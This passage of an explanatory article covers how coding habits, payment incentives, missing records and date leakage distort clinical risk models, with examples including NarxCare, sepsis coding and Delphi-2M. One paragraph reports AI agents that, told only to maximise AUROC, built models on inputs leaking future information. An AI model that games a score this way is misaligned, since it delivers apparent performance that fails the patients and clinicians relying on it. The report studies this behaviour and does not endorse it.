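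The second reason is confounding by indication built into the formula. The score counts buprenorphine towards a patient's total opioid dose, so starting treatment for addiction can raise her apparent risk of overdose. A pharmacist who trusted that score might refuse to supply the drug meant to protect her. Bamboo Health tells clinicians to check for this and offers a newer version of the score that it says performs better.

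In a study led by Cochran, 1,523 people collecting opioid prescriptions at 19 pharmacies in Ohio and Indiana took a World Health Organization questionnaire on substance use. Bamboo Health (2021) announced that the study had found NarxCare effective as an initial screen. The researchers had no relationship with the company, according to a press release carried by TMCnet (2021). A later review, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Prescribing in Opioid Use Disorder Care*, describes what appears to be the same study less favourably, reporting only fair agreement between the score and the questionnaire, with notable numbers of false positives and false negatives. The study tested the opioid Narx Score, so it provides little evidence about the score for overdose deaths.

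McElfresh and colleagues found three public studies of NarxCare's overdose score, all on patients in Ohio, Indiana or Michigan. The score was somewhat predictive, about as good as simple warning signs. Nobody had published results for separate groups of patients or tested whether the software improves patients' health. McElfresh and colleagues contrast NarxCare with STORM, a risk model for US veterans built by the government department where several of them work. STORM's developers tested it on over 1.1 million patients, and researchers evaluated its effects in randomised studies. STORM has problems too, including worse predictions for women and for older and non-white veterans.

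McElfresh and colleagues cite patients' accounts in the magazine *WIRED* of harm associated with NarxCare, and describe how a pharmacist who overestimates a patient's risk may refuse a prescription and leave her in disabling pain. In *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026) write that reports of patients losing pain treatment because of the scores are increasing, especially in marginalised communities. Neither paper estimates how often this happens. It would be hard to measure, because a doctor could see the same prescriptions without the score and might refuse opioids anyway.

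Bamboo Health replies that the overdose score does not predict whether someone will die of an overdose, and that clinicians should use it only as a prompt to review the patient's history. The company adds that the score leaves out mental illness, lung disease, past overdoses and other relevant factors. In a 2023 document, it also warns against using a score as the only reason to provide or refuse a drug. But in the same document, it describes a model trained on overdose deaths and calls the score more predictive than any single factor. McElfresh and colleagues also found that user guides recommended specific actions for different ranges of the score, while marketing materials said it should only raise awareness.

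Wang and colleagues tried to rebuild the overdose score from the company's published description, using California's monitoring database and a large set of insurance claims. Their models had positive predictive values between 1% and 32%, far below the 75% the company reported. They suggest that the company may have used undisclosed inputs or processing steps, or that data leakage may have inflated its figure.

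Much of the gap has a simpler explanation, which is how common the predicted outcomes were. Their models predicted the start of addiction treatment in the monitoring data and opioid-related diagnoses in the claims. About 1% of patients in the first dataset had the outcome, compared with about 11% in the second. At those rates, the company's own sensitivity and specificity would give positive predictive values of about 3% and 27%, within the range that Wang and colleagues found. Their result therefore isn't good evidence of hidden inputs, though it does show that the 75% figure is of little use to a doctor.

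NarxCare remained in wide use when they published in February 2026. They report that it had avoided the review the FDA requires before a medical device is sold, although FDA guidance treats software that produces a risk score for a disease as a device. Some states are adding other information to their systems. Bamboo Health (2025) announced that Ohio's monitoring system would alert clinicians to a patient's earlier overdose, a known risk factor that is not among the nine inputs.

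## How do coding and recording habits mislead models?

Diagnosis codes, like prescriptions, depend on where a patient receives care. Two people with the same illness can have different codes because only one hospital's doctors recorded the diagnosis, only one hospital earned money from the code, or one person's hospital file never reached the database. A model trained on the codes may learn these institutional habits along with the signs of disease.

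### Where the diagnosis gets lost

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. *Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance* (Schwarzkopf, Rose and colleagues, 2023) checked how well German hospitals code it. The study compared the discharge codes that ten hospitals used for payment with the medical charts of 10,334 admissions between 2015 and 2017. Study doctors read each chart and applied a fixed definition, so they could identify sepsis even if the treating doctor had never named it.

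After weighting the sample to represent all admissions, the researchers estimated that 3.3% involved severe sepsis (sepsis with organ failure), compared with 1.4% based on the codes. Missing codes were a much bigger problem than wrong ones. Only 34.4% of patients with severe sepsis had the code, while about 83% of patients with the code had severe sepsis.

Cases went missing at two points. The medical records named sepsis for only 49.7% of the patients who had severe sepsis. When the records named it, 61.8% of patients got the code, compared with 7.6% when they didn't. Together these figures give

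(49.7% × 61.8%) + (50.3% × 7.6%) = 34.5%

which matches the measured share apart from rounding. Even if doctors had named every case, more than a third would probably still have lacked a code. Schwarzkopf and colleagues think the likely reason is that a sepsis diagnosis often brings a German hospital no extra money. They did not study the coders' decisions, so this remains a plausible guess.

The hospital with the most complete coding recorded 58.5% of its severe sepsis cases, and the one with the least complete coding recorded 10.7%. If both had the condition in 3.3% of admissions, their recorded rates would be about 1.9% and 0.35%. A model trained on those codes would estimate more than five times the risk for patients at the first hospital. Removing the hospital's name from the inputs might not help, since a preference for certain codes or drugs can also identify a hospital.

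Patients with a code were also sicker than those without one. Of the patients coded with severe sepsis, 41.9% died in hospital, compared with 27.8% of all patients whose charts showed it. A model that learned the risk of death from coded cases would therefore overestimate it for many patients whose severe sepsis was not coded.

Eight of the ten hospitals were university hospitals, and the researchers recruited all ten through existing sepsis networks, so the exact percentages may not apply to Germany as a whole.

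The organisation of a health system also affects its records. In countries where patients need a general practitioner's referral to see a specialist, general practitioners usually have a fairly stable list of patients, as Verheij and colleagues explain, so an analyst can count the patients who did not consult as well as those who did. Elsewhere, a practice's records cover only people who consulted it, and a specialist may hold some of their blood pressure readings. These differences can make a disease appear more or less common in one country than in another for reasons unrelated to health.

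Doctors also record more when someone checks their records or pays them for it. By 2013, over 90% of Dutch general practitioners were receiving feedback on the quality of their records, and part of their pay depended on that quality. Verheij and colleagues think Dutch records have probably changed since a 2008 study found them too poor for calculating indicators of good care.

### The same condition in notes and codes

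Missing codes do more harm when patients with a code for a condition are not typical of everyone who has it. In *Identifying health conditions in older adults in textual health records*, Lin, Kuukka and colleagues (2025) found that the two groups can be very different. They used electronic health records from 2010 to 2022 for 102,525 patients of public health services in Central Finland, who were between 50 and 80 years old when their records began.

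The records contained 10.6 million passages of free text, including doctors' and nurses' notes, physiotherapy reports and accounts of phone calls. The researchers trained a language model to recognise falls, incontinence, loneliness and limited mobility, using 1,000 to 5,000 passages that experts had labelled for each condition. For falls and incontinence, they could compare the first mention in the notes with the first diagnosis code.

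They then estimated how strongly each condition predicted death from any cause, after adjusting for age and sex. A *hazard ratio* compares the rate of death in people with a condition to the rate in people without it. A ratio of 2 means people with the condition die at twice the rate, and a ratio of 1 means the rates are the same.

| | People identified from notes | People identified from codes | Hazard ratio from notes | Hazard ratio from codes |
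|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | 31,987 | 4,090 | 1.31 | 1.04 |
| Incontinence | 7,059 | 3,873 | 1.99 | 0.65 |

The notes contained about 90% of the coded falls and many that were not coded. Lin and colleagues explain that doctors typically code a fall when it causes an injury, and such falls may be only weakly related to how long the patient will live. A fall without an obvious injury, for example in a nursing home, may appear only in the notes. These falls may be part of a series, and so may be a better sign of frailty.

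People whose notes mentioned incontinence died at about twice the rate of others, but people with a code for it died at a rate 35% lower than those without one. A model given only the codes would link incontinence to a lower risk of death.

Lin and colleagues explain the low hazard ratio by noting that 78% of people with the code were still alive at the end of the study. But about 79% of the whole group was still alive too, so the coded patients had roughly average mortality before any adjustment. The low hazard ratio means that they did better than other people of their age and sex, and the survival figure doesn't explain why.

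The language model identified, from notes, only 31% of the people with an incontinence code. Women made up 79% of the coded group but 57% of the group from the notes. One possible explanation, which the study did not test, is that doctors enter the code when a fairly healthy person seeks treatment for incontinence, while nurses mention incontinence in their notes when they look after someone frail. Adjusting for age and sex would not remove that difference in frailty.

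Errors by the language model could explain some of the mismatch. In tests against the experts' labels, it found 84% of the mentions of incontinence, and 78% of the mentions it identified were correct. The researchers think these errors are unlikely to explain such a small overlap. They suggest that the notes of some patients with the code never mentioned the condition.

Lin and colleagues found no diagnosis code for needing help or equipment to move around, although people with this need died at 2.19 times the rate of others. A model trained on claims would have to infer limited mobility from a proxy such as a home visit. Notes do not always add useful information, though. Loneliness in the notes had a hazard ratio of 0.97, possibly because the language model couldn't distinguish brief loneliness from long-term loneliness.

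### A problem list that nobody maintains

Doctors also enter codes for their own use in the electronic health record's problem list, which many researchers use to measure how ill patients are. Daskivich and colleagues (2018), in *Electronic Health Record Problem Lists*, tested this measure on 1,596 men diagnosed with prostate cancer between 1998 and 2004 at two veterans' medical centres in Southern California.

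The researchers calculated each man's score on the Charlson index of serious diagnoses, once from the problem list and once by reading his notes. They then compared the scores with deaths from causes other than prostate cancer over the next ten years.

| Charlson score | Died within ten years, score from notes | Died within ten years, score from problem list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 55% |
| 1 | 57% | 64% |
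| 2 | 64% | 62% |
| 3 or more | 83% | 58% |

Mortality rose steadily with the score taken from the notes, but with the score taken from the problem list, men with three or more points died at almost the same rate as men with none.

The main reason is that the lists left out most cases of serious disease. They included 46% of the diabetes that the researchers found in the notes, 23% of the heart failure, 8% of the heart attacks and 1% of the liver disease. Many sick men therefore had a score of zero, which raised the death rate in what should have been the healthiest group. The lists rarely included a disease that a man did not have. For each of the seven diseases, at least 94% of men without it had no entry for it.

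Daskivich and colleagues blame the way doctors maintain problem lists. Adding or removing a condition is voluntary and separate from billing, and doctors have little incentive to do it. Older entries are sometimes dropped to make room for current problems, which can remove a major chronic disease from the list. A long list may therefore partly reflect how conscientiously the doctor updates it.

The records are more than 20 years old, and one researcher read almost all the charts. A second researcher checked 5% of them and gave the same score in 77.5% of cases. The exact percentages may not apply to a modern hospital. But Daskivich and colleagues saw no improvement between the earlier and later years of their study, and they argued in 2018 that doctors still had little reason to keep problem lists up to date. They add that US clinics may copy outpatient claims from these lists, in which case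 an insurer's data would contain the same gaps.

### How the data source changes a hospital's rank

A fair comparison of hospitals' death rates has to take account of how sick their patients were. Analysts usually train a model on patients from all the hospitals to predict each patient's risk of death, and add up the risks to get the number of deaths expected at each hospital. They then calculate

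standardised mortality ratio = observed deaths / expected deaths

A ratio above 1 suggests worse care than average. But if the model relies on codes, the expected number also depends on how thoroughly a hospital codes.

Suppose two hospitals each treat 1,000 equally ill sepsis patients, and 150 die at each. One hospital codes every case of shock, so the model predicts 170 deaths. The other often omits the code, so the model predicts 130. Their ratios of actual to predicted deaths are 0.88 and 1.15, so the second hospital looks much worse even though its patients did just as well.

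To measure how much the choice of data matters, Rhee, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Risk Adjustment Using Clinical vs Administrative Data*, ranked 200 US hospitals by how many of their sepsis patients died in 2013 and 2014, using 245,808 cases. All the main rankings used the same patients. One model adjusted for age, other illnesses and codes for severe illness, such as shock and dialysis. Another replaced the severity codes with clinical data, including laboratory results and the use of drugs to raise blood pressure.

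Of the 50 hospitals that ranked worst by the codes, 21 moved into a better quarter of the table when ranked by the clinical data. Of the 50 that ranked best by the codes, 14 moved into a worse quarter. The researchers found no sign that a hospital's size, region or teaching status predicted whether it would move.

The changes don't prove that the second ranking was right. In earlier tests at two of the study's hospital groups, the clinical model predicted deaths better (AUROC of about 0.83, compared with 0.77), but it also included treatments that depend on doctors' decisions. The researchers also required a blood culture order and several days of antibiotics to identify sepsis, so a hospital that ordered few cultures would seem to have fewer cases. Some hospitals may have moved to a different quarter of the ranking after only a small change in their ratio. The two sets of ratios still had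 a correlation of 0.72, so the codes contained much of the same information.

The German study found that using codes to identify sepsis cases distorted such comparisons far more than using them for risk factors. When Schwarzkopf and colleagues identified sepsis from the charts and took only the risk factors from codes, the hospitals' adjusted death rates had a correlation of 0.91 with rates calculated entirely from charts. When they also used codes to identify the sepsis cases, the correlation fell to 0.09.

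A correlation based on ten hospitals is imprecise, and the American results were less extreme. When Rhee and colleagues used codes for both steps, the correlation with the clinical results was about 0.7. Even so, 18 of the 50 worst hospitals by one set of sepsis codes moved to a better quartile when they were ranked on clinical data.

### When a code is worth money

When hospitals are paid more for patients whose codes show more severe illness, they have less reason to turn away people who need expensive care, but more reason to look for every condition that raises the payment. The extra codes can mislead a model even when they are accurate.

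Suppose two hospitals each treat 100 pneumonia patients with severe kidney injury, of whom 30 die, and 100 with mild kidney injury, of whom 6 die. The first hospital has a fixed budget, and its coders record only the severe cases. The second earns extra for any kidney injury, so its coders record both. Among patients with the code, 30% die at the first hospital but only 18% at the second. A model that learned the 30% rate at the first hospital would predict 60 deaths among the second's 200 coded patients, when only 36 die.

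Trends in claims codes can differ widely from trends in patients' health. Chanu Rhee and others tracked sepsis in 409 US hospitals between 2009 and 2014, using both claims codes and clinical data from electronic health records. According to *Clinical Data Analysis Finds Sepsis Incidence and Outcome of Death or Discharge*, a summary by the hospice company VITAS, incidence rose by 10.3% a year in the claims but by only 0.6% in the clinical data, which was not a significant change. Over five years, those rates amount to increases of about 63% and 3%.

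In the claims data, sepsis also appeared to become less deadly, while the clinical data showed no significant change in the share of patients who died or went to a hospice. More thorough coding can raise the number of recorded cases and lower their death rate without any change in patients' health. The German hospitals coded about 140 cases of severe sepsis per 10,000 admissions, and 42% of those patients died. If the hospitals had coded every case in the charts and no others, the count would have been about 330 per 10,000 and the death rate among coded cases would have been 28%.

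Payment is only one possible cause of the American trend. Doctors were also becoming more aware of sepsis, and the figures do not separate the two effects. *Improving documentation and coding for acute organ dysfunction biases estimates* compared organ failure codes with clinical measurements in patients who had a blood culture order at two Boston hospitals between 2005 and 2013. It attributed bias in the apparent trends to better documentation and coding, but this does not show how much of the improvement was due to payment.

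Bonuses for good results can also encourage doctors to record more conditions. In a US demonstration programme cited by Daskivich and colleagues, seven of ten groups of doctors earned a total of $108 million by sharing in the savings they made. Programmes like this may adjust a group's results for how ill its patients seem to be. A group that records more conditions then appears to treat sicker people, so its results look better for the same care.

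### Predictions that follow the source of the records

Research databases often combine records from several institutions, and some people's records are less complete than others'. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) found that its model had learned patterns created by these gaps.

The model, Delphi-2M, adapts the design of GPT-2, an early language model. It predicts a person's next diagnosis and how soon it will come, instead of the next word in a text. The researchers trained it on the past diagnoses, sex, body mass, smoking and drinking of 402,799 UK Biobank participants. It covers more than 1,000 diseases, and its average AUROC was about 0.76 among people of the same sex and similar age.

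UK Biobank assembled the diagnoses from participants' own reports, general practice records, hospital admissions, and cancer and death registers. Some sources were unavailable for some people and periods. If someone's hospital records were missing, a whole set of diagnoses would be missing at once, including most heart attacks and cases of septicaemia, a serious blood infection.

Delphi-2M's inputs did not include the source of each diagnosis, but the model could infer it from the kind of disease. For diseases that appeared only in hospital records, it predicted rates ten times as high, on average, for people who had other hospital diagnoses as for people who had none. Hospital records supplied 93% of septicaemia diagnoses, and the predicted rate of septicaemia was eight times as high for people with any other hospital data as for people without it.

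Missing hospital records can create a false link between two unrelated diseases. Suppose that 5% of 10,000 people have a heart attack and 2% have septicaemia, independently of each other, but the database has hospital records for only half of them. It will show 250 people with a heart attack, 5 of whom (2%) also have septicaemia. The other 9,750 people include the 5,000 without records, so the database will show only 95 cases of septicaemia among them, or just under 1%. A heart attack then seems to double the risk of septicaemia, although it has no effect.

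Some of the real pattern must reflect illness, because people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker. Shmatko and colleagues accept that some links may be true paths from one disease to another, but conclude that others appear to be artefacts of incomplete data. They do not estimate how much of the tenfold difference comes from each.

The researchers could not answer that question with their internal tests. Predicted rates closely matched recorded rates in UK Biobank participants held out of training, but those participants' records had the same kinds of gaps as the training records.

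The researchers also tested the model, without retraining it, on 1.93 million people in Denmark, where a national register covers hospital admissions for the whole population. Its average AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in a similar test on UK Biobank. Missing hospital files should be much less of a problem in Denmark, so the small drop suggests that the model's ability to rank people does not depend mainly on gaps in the British data. But AUROC measures only ranking, so predicted rates could still be far too high or too low for people with certain kinds of record.

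Such errors would matter if models like Delphi-2M were used, as Shmatko and colleagues suggest they could be, to help choose people for screening and identify communities whose future health needs might go unmet. If a region sent few hospital records to the database, the model could underestimate its residents' risk of serious disease, and a planner might give the region too little money.

Removing bad records before training is unlikely to solve the problem. *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026), a paper on large models trained on patient records, points out that biases from data collection, coding, ordering, care and billing overlap, so each is hard to isolate. A filter for unusual records will also miss any that fit a biased routine. At the German hospital that coded about a tenth of its severe sepsis cases, for example, a case without a code would look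 normal. The paper proposes that developers write down which deviations are clinically meaningful and which are artefacts of recording, so that clinicians can check the rules before training begins.

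## How can dates and study design create predictors that vanish in use?

Leakage can also arise when a developer turning years of records into training examples gets the dates wrong or selects patients based on what later happened to them.

### Diagnosis codes from the end of the stay

Hospital coders usually assign diagnosis codes after a patient leaves, but a database may store them with the admission date. Suppose a woman enters hospital with unexplained abdominal pain. Doctors find appendicitis, and days later she goes into septic shock, her heart stops and she dies. Only the pain is on record on the first day, but a model given all the codes for her stay could use the cardiac arrest to predict her death.

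In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how well diagnosis codes alone predict death. They used electronic health records from 422,534 admissions in MIMIC-IV, 2.0% of which ended in death. Three models that used only these codes had AUROCs between 0.971 and 0.976, higher than those of published models with many more inputs from the same records. The strongest predictors included codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. One model also relied on a code for a minor eye injury, perhaps because doctors record small problems when a patient is otherwise stable.

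The researchers also reviewed 100 prediction studies based on MIMIC-IV or its predecessor, starting with the most cited. Of the 92 that predicted an outcome within the same admission, 37 used diagnosis codes from that admission, despite warnings against this in the documentation for both databases.

Doctors know about some coded conditions, such as diabetes or a broken leg, when a patient arrives, so the AUROC of 0.97 doesn't show how much the models gained from hindsight. Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LeakBench*, came closer to measuring this by fitting models with and without late information. One of their datasets contained the administrative front pages of 1.79 million admissions to 12 Chinese hospitals, where 0.52% of patients died. The models were supposed to predict at admission whether a patient would die, so length of stay, procedures, and diagnoses not present on admission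 counted as leakage.

AUPRC measures accuracy by averaging positive predictive value across all levels of sensitivity. Random guessing would score about 0.005 here. A model built by an AI agent had an AUPRC of 0.28 with leaking inputs and 0.14 without them, so half of its apparent performance came from information it would not have in use.

AUROC can understate this kind of inflation. In a second test on MIMIC-IV, where the leaked variables were length of stay, procedures and late laboratory results, leakage raised AUPRC by 0.38 but AUROC by only 0.07. When deaths are rare, even a model without leakage ranks most survivors below most of the patients who die. Leakage mainly improves the ordering of the few patients ranked at highest risk, who account for a small share of the pairs that AUROC compares.

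The Chinese comparison doesn't separate the effect of diagnosis codes from that of the other leaks, and its lower figure may still be too high. It relied on a flag that shows whether each diagnosis was present on admission. Ramadan and colleagues point out that coders in the United States add this flag after they have assigned the codes. If Chinese hospitals work similarly, a condition flagged as present on admission may not have been discovered until days later.

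Some US codes are also exempt from the flag. According to *Comparative Effectiveness of New Approaches to Improve Mortality Risk Models*, which used Medicare claims, the 2016 list of exempt codes included palliative care. The researchers removed it from their own list. A developer who treated every exempt code as known on arrival would have included one of the strongest signs that a patient was about to die. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using the time the hospital's system stored each item and asking clinicians what they would know at the time of prediction.

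This problem is much older than today's models. Iezzoni, Ash and Shwartz (1998) compared ways of predicting death after heart bypass surgery and found that measures based on discharge codes outperformed those based on clinical data. They suspected that the codes recorded life-threatening complications from late in the stay. Such codes can also distort hospital rankings. *Accuracy of Hospital Report Cards Based on Administrative Data* (2006) explains that if analysts mistake complications for earlier illnesses, a hospital that causes many complications appears to treat sicker patients and gets credit for it.

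### Other clues from later in the record

Variables other than diagnosis codes can also give a model information that would not yet be available when it makes a prediction. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) describes an audit of the researchers' own model, which predicted death using data from the first 48 hours of intensive care. They found that an earlier version had used total length of stay, which is unknown until discharge, and they replaced all their previous results.

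*Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) warns that, near the end of a stay, comfort care orders and the withdrawal of treatment can reveal that a patient will die. Its main test in intensive care therefore used only the first 48 hours of data.

A developer can also create a leak by collecting data over different periods for different patients. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* describes a common version, in which the data cover patients with sepsis only up to its onset but cover everyone else for the whole stay. Patients usually come off a ventilator near discharge, so coming off one then seems to predict that a patient won't get sepsis.

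Labels can also come from the wrong date. *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies* (2026) traced the diagnosis labels in a chest X-ray dataset to the patients' admissions. Only 36.0% of the X-rays had labels from their own admission, while 31.9% had labels from an earlier one and 32.0% from a later one. Using the right admission changed at least one label for 36.8% of the X-rays.

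AI agents that build models can introduce these errors without a person noticing. Bao and colleagues asked agents to maximise AUROC on artificial hospital data without telling them when the prediction would be made. Agents running GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used leaking inputs in all ten runs. When the instructions said to predict at admission and use nothing recorded later, neither used them in any of ten runs. Claude Fable 5.1 avoided leaking inputs under both instructions, but it had only three runs under each.

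A simple algorithm that added whichever input most improved the score also chose the leaks, so the cause seems to be a goal that rewards accuracy without regard to the prediction date. A filter for suspicious input names stopped working once the researchers renamed the inputs, but tracing each input to its source and date still caught every leak in that test.

### Sampling patients just before their diagnosis

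A *case-control study* compares people who have a disease (cases) with people who don't (controls). Researchers devised it for settings where data were expensive to collect, according to *A plea to stop using the case‐control design in retrospective database studies*. In a claims database the data already exist, but the design is still convenient for rare diseases because researchers can use every case without processing the records of millions of healthy people.

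A predictor can fail in use when a developer chooses each case's data by counting back from the diagnosis, for example by taking the records from three months earlier. Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal bias in case-control design*, call this error *temporal bias*. The model is trained on future cases at only one late stage, when their symptoms and tests may already stand out, but a doctor sees patients at every stage and can't know who is three months from a diagnosis.

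Suppose that 60% of people with a certain cancer have an abdominal scan in the three months before diagnosis, and hardly any have one earlier. A study that samples every case in those three months will find that a recent scan identifies 60% of cases. But if a clinic scores everybody on one day, only about a twelfth of the people who will be diagnosed in the next three years are within three months of diagnosis. A recent scan identifies about 5% (60% / 12) of these future cases.

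Yuan and colleagues demonstrated the effect with childbirth, because the length of a pregnancy is well known. They used 2015 insurance claims for 30,000 women who gave birth between February and December and 30,000 matched controls who did not give birth that year. They trained one set of models on a month of claims from three months before the birth, when the mothers were about six months pregnant. These models did well on test data selected in the same way, but their accuracy fell sharply when they used January's claims to predict who would give birth that year.

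Most of the new errors were missed births. Many of the women who gave birth between October and December had no signs of pregnancy in January, and the models classified them as controls with high confidence. Models trained on January's claims instead had intermediate accuracy and made less certain predictions for these women. A more complex neural network did better than logistic regression on the artificial test but worse on the realistic one, so the added complexity did not make up for badly chosen data.

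The researchers acknowledge that childbirth is an extreme case because its signs appear suddenly. A disease that develops over years should produce a smaller error. The researchers also examined a published link between heart attacks and lipoprotein(a), a blood protein that the original study had measured in heart attack patients only at the time of the attack. In simulations where the protein level changed gradually before the attack, the link shrank to between 17% and 64% of its reported size. When the simulated level jumped very early and then stayed constant, nearly all of the link remained, but the original data can't be used to tell which pattern occurred.

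The most direct remedy is to follow everyone forward from a date that a clinic could also use, such as 1 January or a patient's 60th birthday. A developer can instead sample each case at one or more random times before diagnosis, provided the samples go back far enough to include time when the person was still healthy.

### Removing the last months before pancreatic cancer

Pancreatic cancer is a natural target for prediction because doctors usually find it late. In *A deep learning algorithm to predict risk of pancreatic cancer*, Placido, Yuan and colleagues (2023) trained models on hospital diagnosis codes from a Danish national registry. They used the records of 6.2 million patients, 23,985 of whom had pancreatic cancer. They cut off each patient's history at many different points, not only shortly before diagnosis. This avoids part of the problem that affected the childbirth models.

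Even so, the codes were concentrated near the diagnosis. Patients with the cancer had 95,358 codes in the three months before diagnosis, compared with 27,131 in the three months before that. The most informative codes close to diagnosis included jaundice, abdominal pain and weight loss, which would already make a doctor think of pancreatic cancer. They also included a tumour of the digestive organs, which may be the same cancer under a vaguer name.

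The researchers therefore trained further models with an *exclusion window*, leaving out codes from the last 3, 6 or 12 months before diagnosis. The AUROC for cancer within three years fell from 0.879 to 0.843, 0.829 and 0.827 respectively. Excluding the last three months caused most of the drop, which suggests that the advantage from late codes came mainly from the final work-up.

The loss is much larger for a screening programme that can examine only a few people. When the model used all codes, about 320 of the 1,000 people it ranked at highest risk, out of a million aged 50 or over, would have pancreatic cancer within a year. With a three-month exclusion window, about 70 would. Placido and colleagues treat 70 as a conservative estimate of how many patients the model would newly bring to doctors' attention, since doctors may already be watching some of the 320.

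An exclusion window helps estimate what a model adds before the work-up begins, but clinics can't reproduce it because nobody knows which patients are in the last three months before diagnosis. It may also remove early symptoms that a doctor has overlooked from the data.

The Danish model lost far more accuracy when it was applied to the records of US military veterans, where its AUROC was 0.710, down from 0.879 in Denmark. A new model trained on the veterans' records reached 0.775, or 0.76 with a three-month exclusion window.

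| | Denmark | US veterans |
|---|---|---|
| Median diagnosis codes per patient | 22 | 188 |
| Median length of record | 23 years | 12 years |
| Share of patients who were men | 50% | 86% |

Placido and colleagues suggest that the drop reflects differences in how often doctors record codes, how readily people seek care and how billing affects both. The two datasets also defined pancreatic cancer differently. Danish cases came from diagnosis codes, while US cases also needed an entry in the veterans' cancer registry. Only 32.4% of veterans with a pancreatic cancer code had such an entry, partly because doctors also used the code for screening visits and past illness. This difference makes it hard to tell how much of the drop came from the model's reliance on Danish coding and care-seeking habits.

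Retraining recovered less than half of the loss. The US model's data included only about 3,400 cancer cases, so more cases might narrow the remaining gap.

### When recent records have no healthy patients

A model that predicts disease within five years needs five years of follow-up to confirm that someone stayed healthy. But every database ends on some date, and people whose records date from shortly before it can't have five years of follow-up. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls of Administrative Censoring in Survival Models with Time-Indexed Inputs*, show how this can make the date of a record look like a predictor of disease. They call the error *administrative-cutoff leakage*. The longest possible follow-up for a record is

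A = cutoff date − record date

Suppose a database has a cutoff at the start of 2026 and gains 1,000 new records at the start of each year, one per person. Each year, 20 people in every group of 1,000 develop a disease.

| Record from | A | Known cases within five years | Known non-cases | Five-year outcome unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 8 years | 100 | 900 | 0 |
| 2024 | 2 years | 40 | 0 | 960 |

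The disease is equally common in the 2018 and 2024 groups. However, a test of five-year predictions can include only people whose five-year outcome is known, so it excludes the 960 people from 2024 whose outcome is not yet known. Everyone left from 2024 is a case, compared with one in ten people from 2018.

A model that gives later records a higher risk therefore appears to predict disease. It ranks the 40 cases from 2024 above all 900 non-cases, which are from 2018, and ties on the 100 cases from 2018, so its AUROC is (40 + 50) / 140, or 0.64. Within the 2018 records alone, its AUROC is 0.5. When a clinic uses the model, all the records it scores are new, so the year can't separate patients and the model may rate everybody as high risk.

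Leaving the date out of the inputs doesn't solve the problem, because a model can infer it from the rest of the record. For example, the diagnosis code for Covid-19 appeared only in 2020, as Albu and colleagues note, so any record containing it must date from 2020 or later. New drugs and new versions of a coding system also indicate a record's approximate date.

Xu and colleagues describe a second mechanism. A hospital can record a cancer as soon as someone finds it, but a person counts as cancer-free only up to her last documented visit or check. Someone who joined recently and stayed well may not have come back yet, so her documented follow-up is even shorter than the cutoff alone would make it. This can also inflate Harrell's C-index, a common measure of how well a model predicts who will develop a disease first.

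They simulated both situations with 10,000 artificial records from 2018 to 2025 and a 2026 cutoff. The inputs contained clues to the date but no information about anyone's risk, so a valid evaluation would give a five-year AUROC of 0.5. The table gives the results for one type of model, with inputs that revealed the date almost perfectly.

| Remedy | AUROC when only the cutoff and random dropout limit follow-up | AUROC when healthy people also have shorter documented follow-up |
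|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Reweighting | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Excluding records less than five years before the cutoff | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Extending follow-up | 0.50 | 0.51 |

Reweighting gives more weight to people with complete follow-up, but it can't add the healthy people missing from recent years. Excluding recent records solved the first problem but only partly solved the second, because later records still had shorter documented follow-up. Results also depended on the model. A Cox model, a standard method for predicting when events occur, performed near chance in the first situation but reached 0.82 in the second.

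### Testing for the cutoff problem

Xu and colleagues propose training a separate model to predict each record's date from its inputs, and counting how many records are too close to the cutoff. They also propose a *date-only benchmark*, which uses the date itself as the risk score. If its five-year AUROC is well above 0.5, a model could score well just by inferring when each record was made.

Another check, the *date-concordance test*, shows whether a trained model has picked up this pattern. It compares pairs of people with the same recorded outcome and similar lengths of follow-up, and measures how often the later record gets the higher predicted risk. The result should be about 0.5 if the model ignores the date. A higher value is only a warning, because the disease may really have become more common over time.

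The researchers applied these checks to 25,511 screening mammograms taken from 8,702 women between January 2013 and August 2020. They trained two models on the same images, one with follow-up to August 2020 and the other with follow-up to August 2025.

| Five-year results | Follow-up to August 2020 | Follow-up to August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms too close to the cutoff | 86% | 7% |
| AUROC from the date alone | 0.96 | 0.55 |
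| AUROC of the trained model | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Date concordance | 0.58 | 0.49 |

With the short follow-up, the date alone predicted the recorded outcome better than the trained model did. The model also seemed more accurate at longer horizons, with an AUROC of 0.71 at two years and 0.86 at five. This is suspicious, because predictions usually get harder as the horizon lengthens. With the longer follow-up, the AUROC was 0.68 at every horizon from two to five years.

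The fall from 0.86 to 0.68 shows that the original five-year score was a poor guide to how well anyone could predict cancer from these images. It doesn't measure how much the first model relied on dates, because the extra follow-up changed both the training data and the test labels.

The real-world evidence comes from one collection of images, but the mechanism applies to any dated record, including a claim or a prescription. The size of the effect in administrative data is unknown. Dates may be easier to infer from administrative data than from images, because the recorded codes and drugs change from year to year.

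The remedy is to make sure that even the latest record has full follow-up:

cutoff date − latest record date ≥ prediction horizon

If the data end at the start of 2026, a model that predicts five years ahead should not use records from after the start of 2021 as predictors. A developer who needs newer records can wait for more follow-up or predict over a shorter period. With insurance claims, the developer also has to check how long each person stayed insured, because someone who changes insurer after a year may have no later diagnoses on file even if she falls ill.

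## What happened when hospitals used a sepsis model that could see treatment orders?

The Epic Sepsis Model is the most closely studied model used in hospitals whose inputs included clinicians' responses to the disease it predicts. Epic Systems, a US company, offers the model as part of the electronic health record software it supplies to a large share of American hospitals. Sepsis contributes to about one in three US hospital deaths. Prompt antibiotics and fluids improve a patient's chances, but the early signs are easy to mistake for another illness. A warning is therefore most useful before a doctor suspects sepsis.

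### What the model used and what it learned to predict

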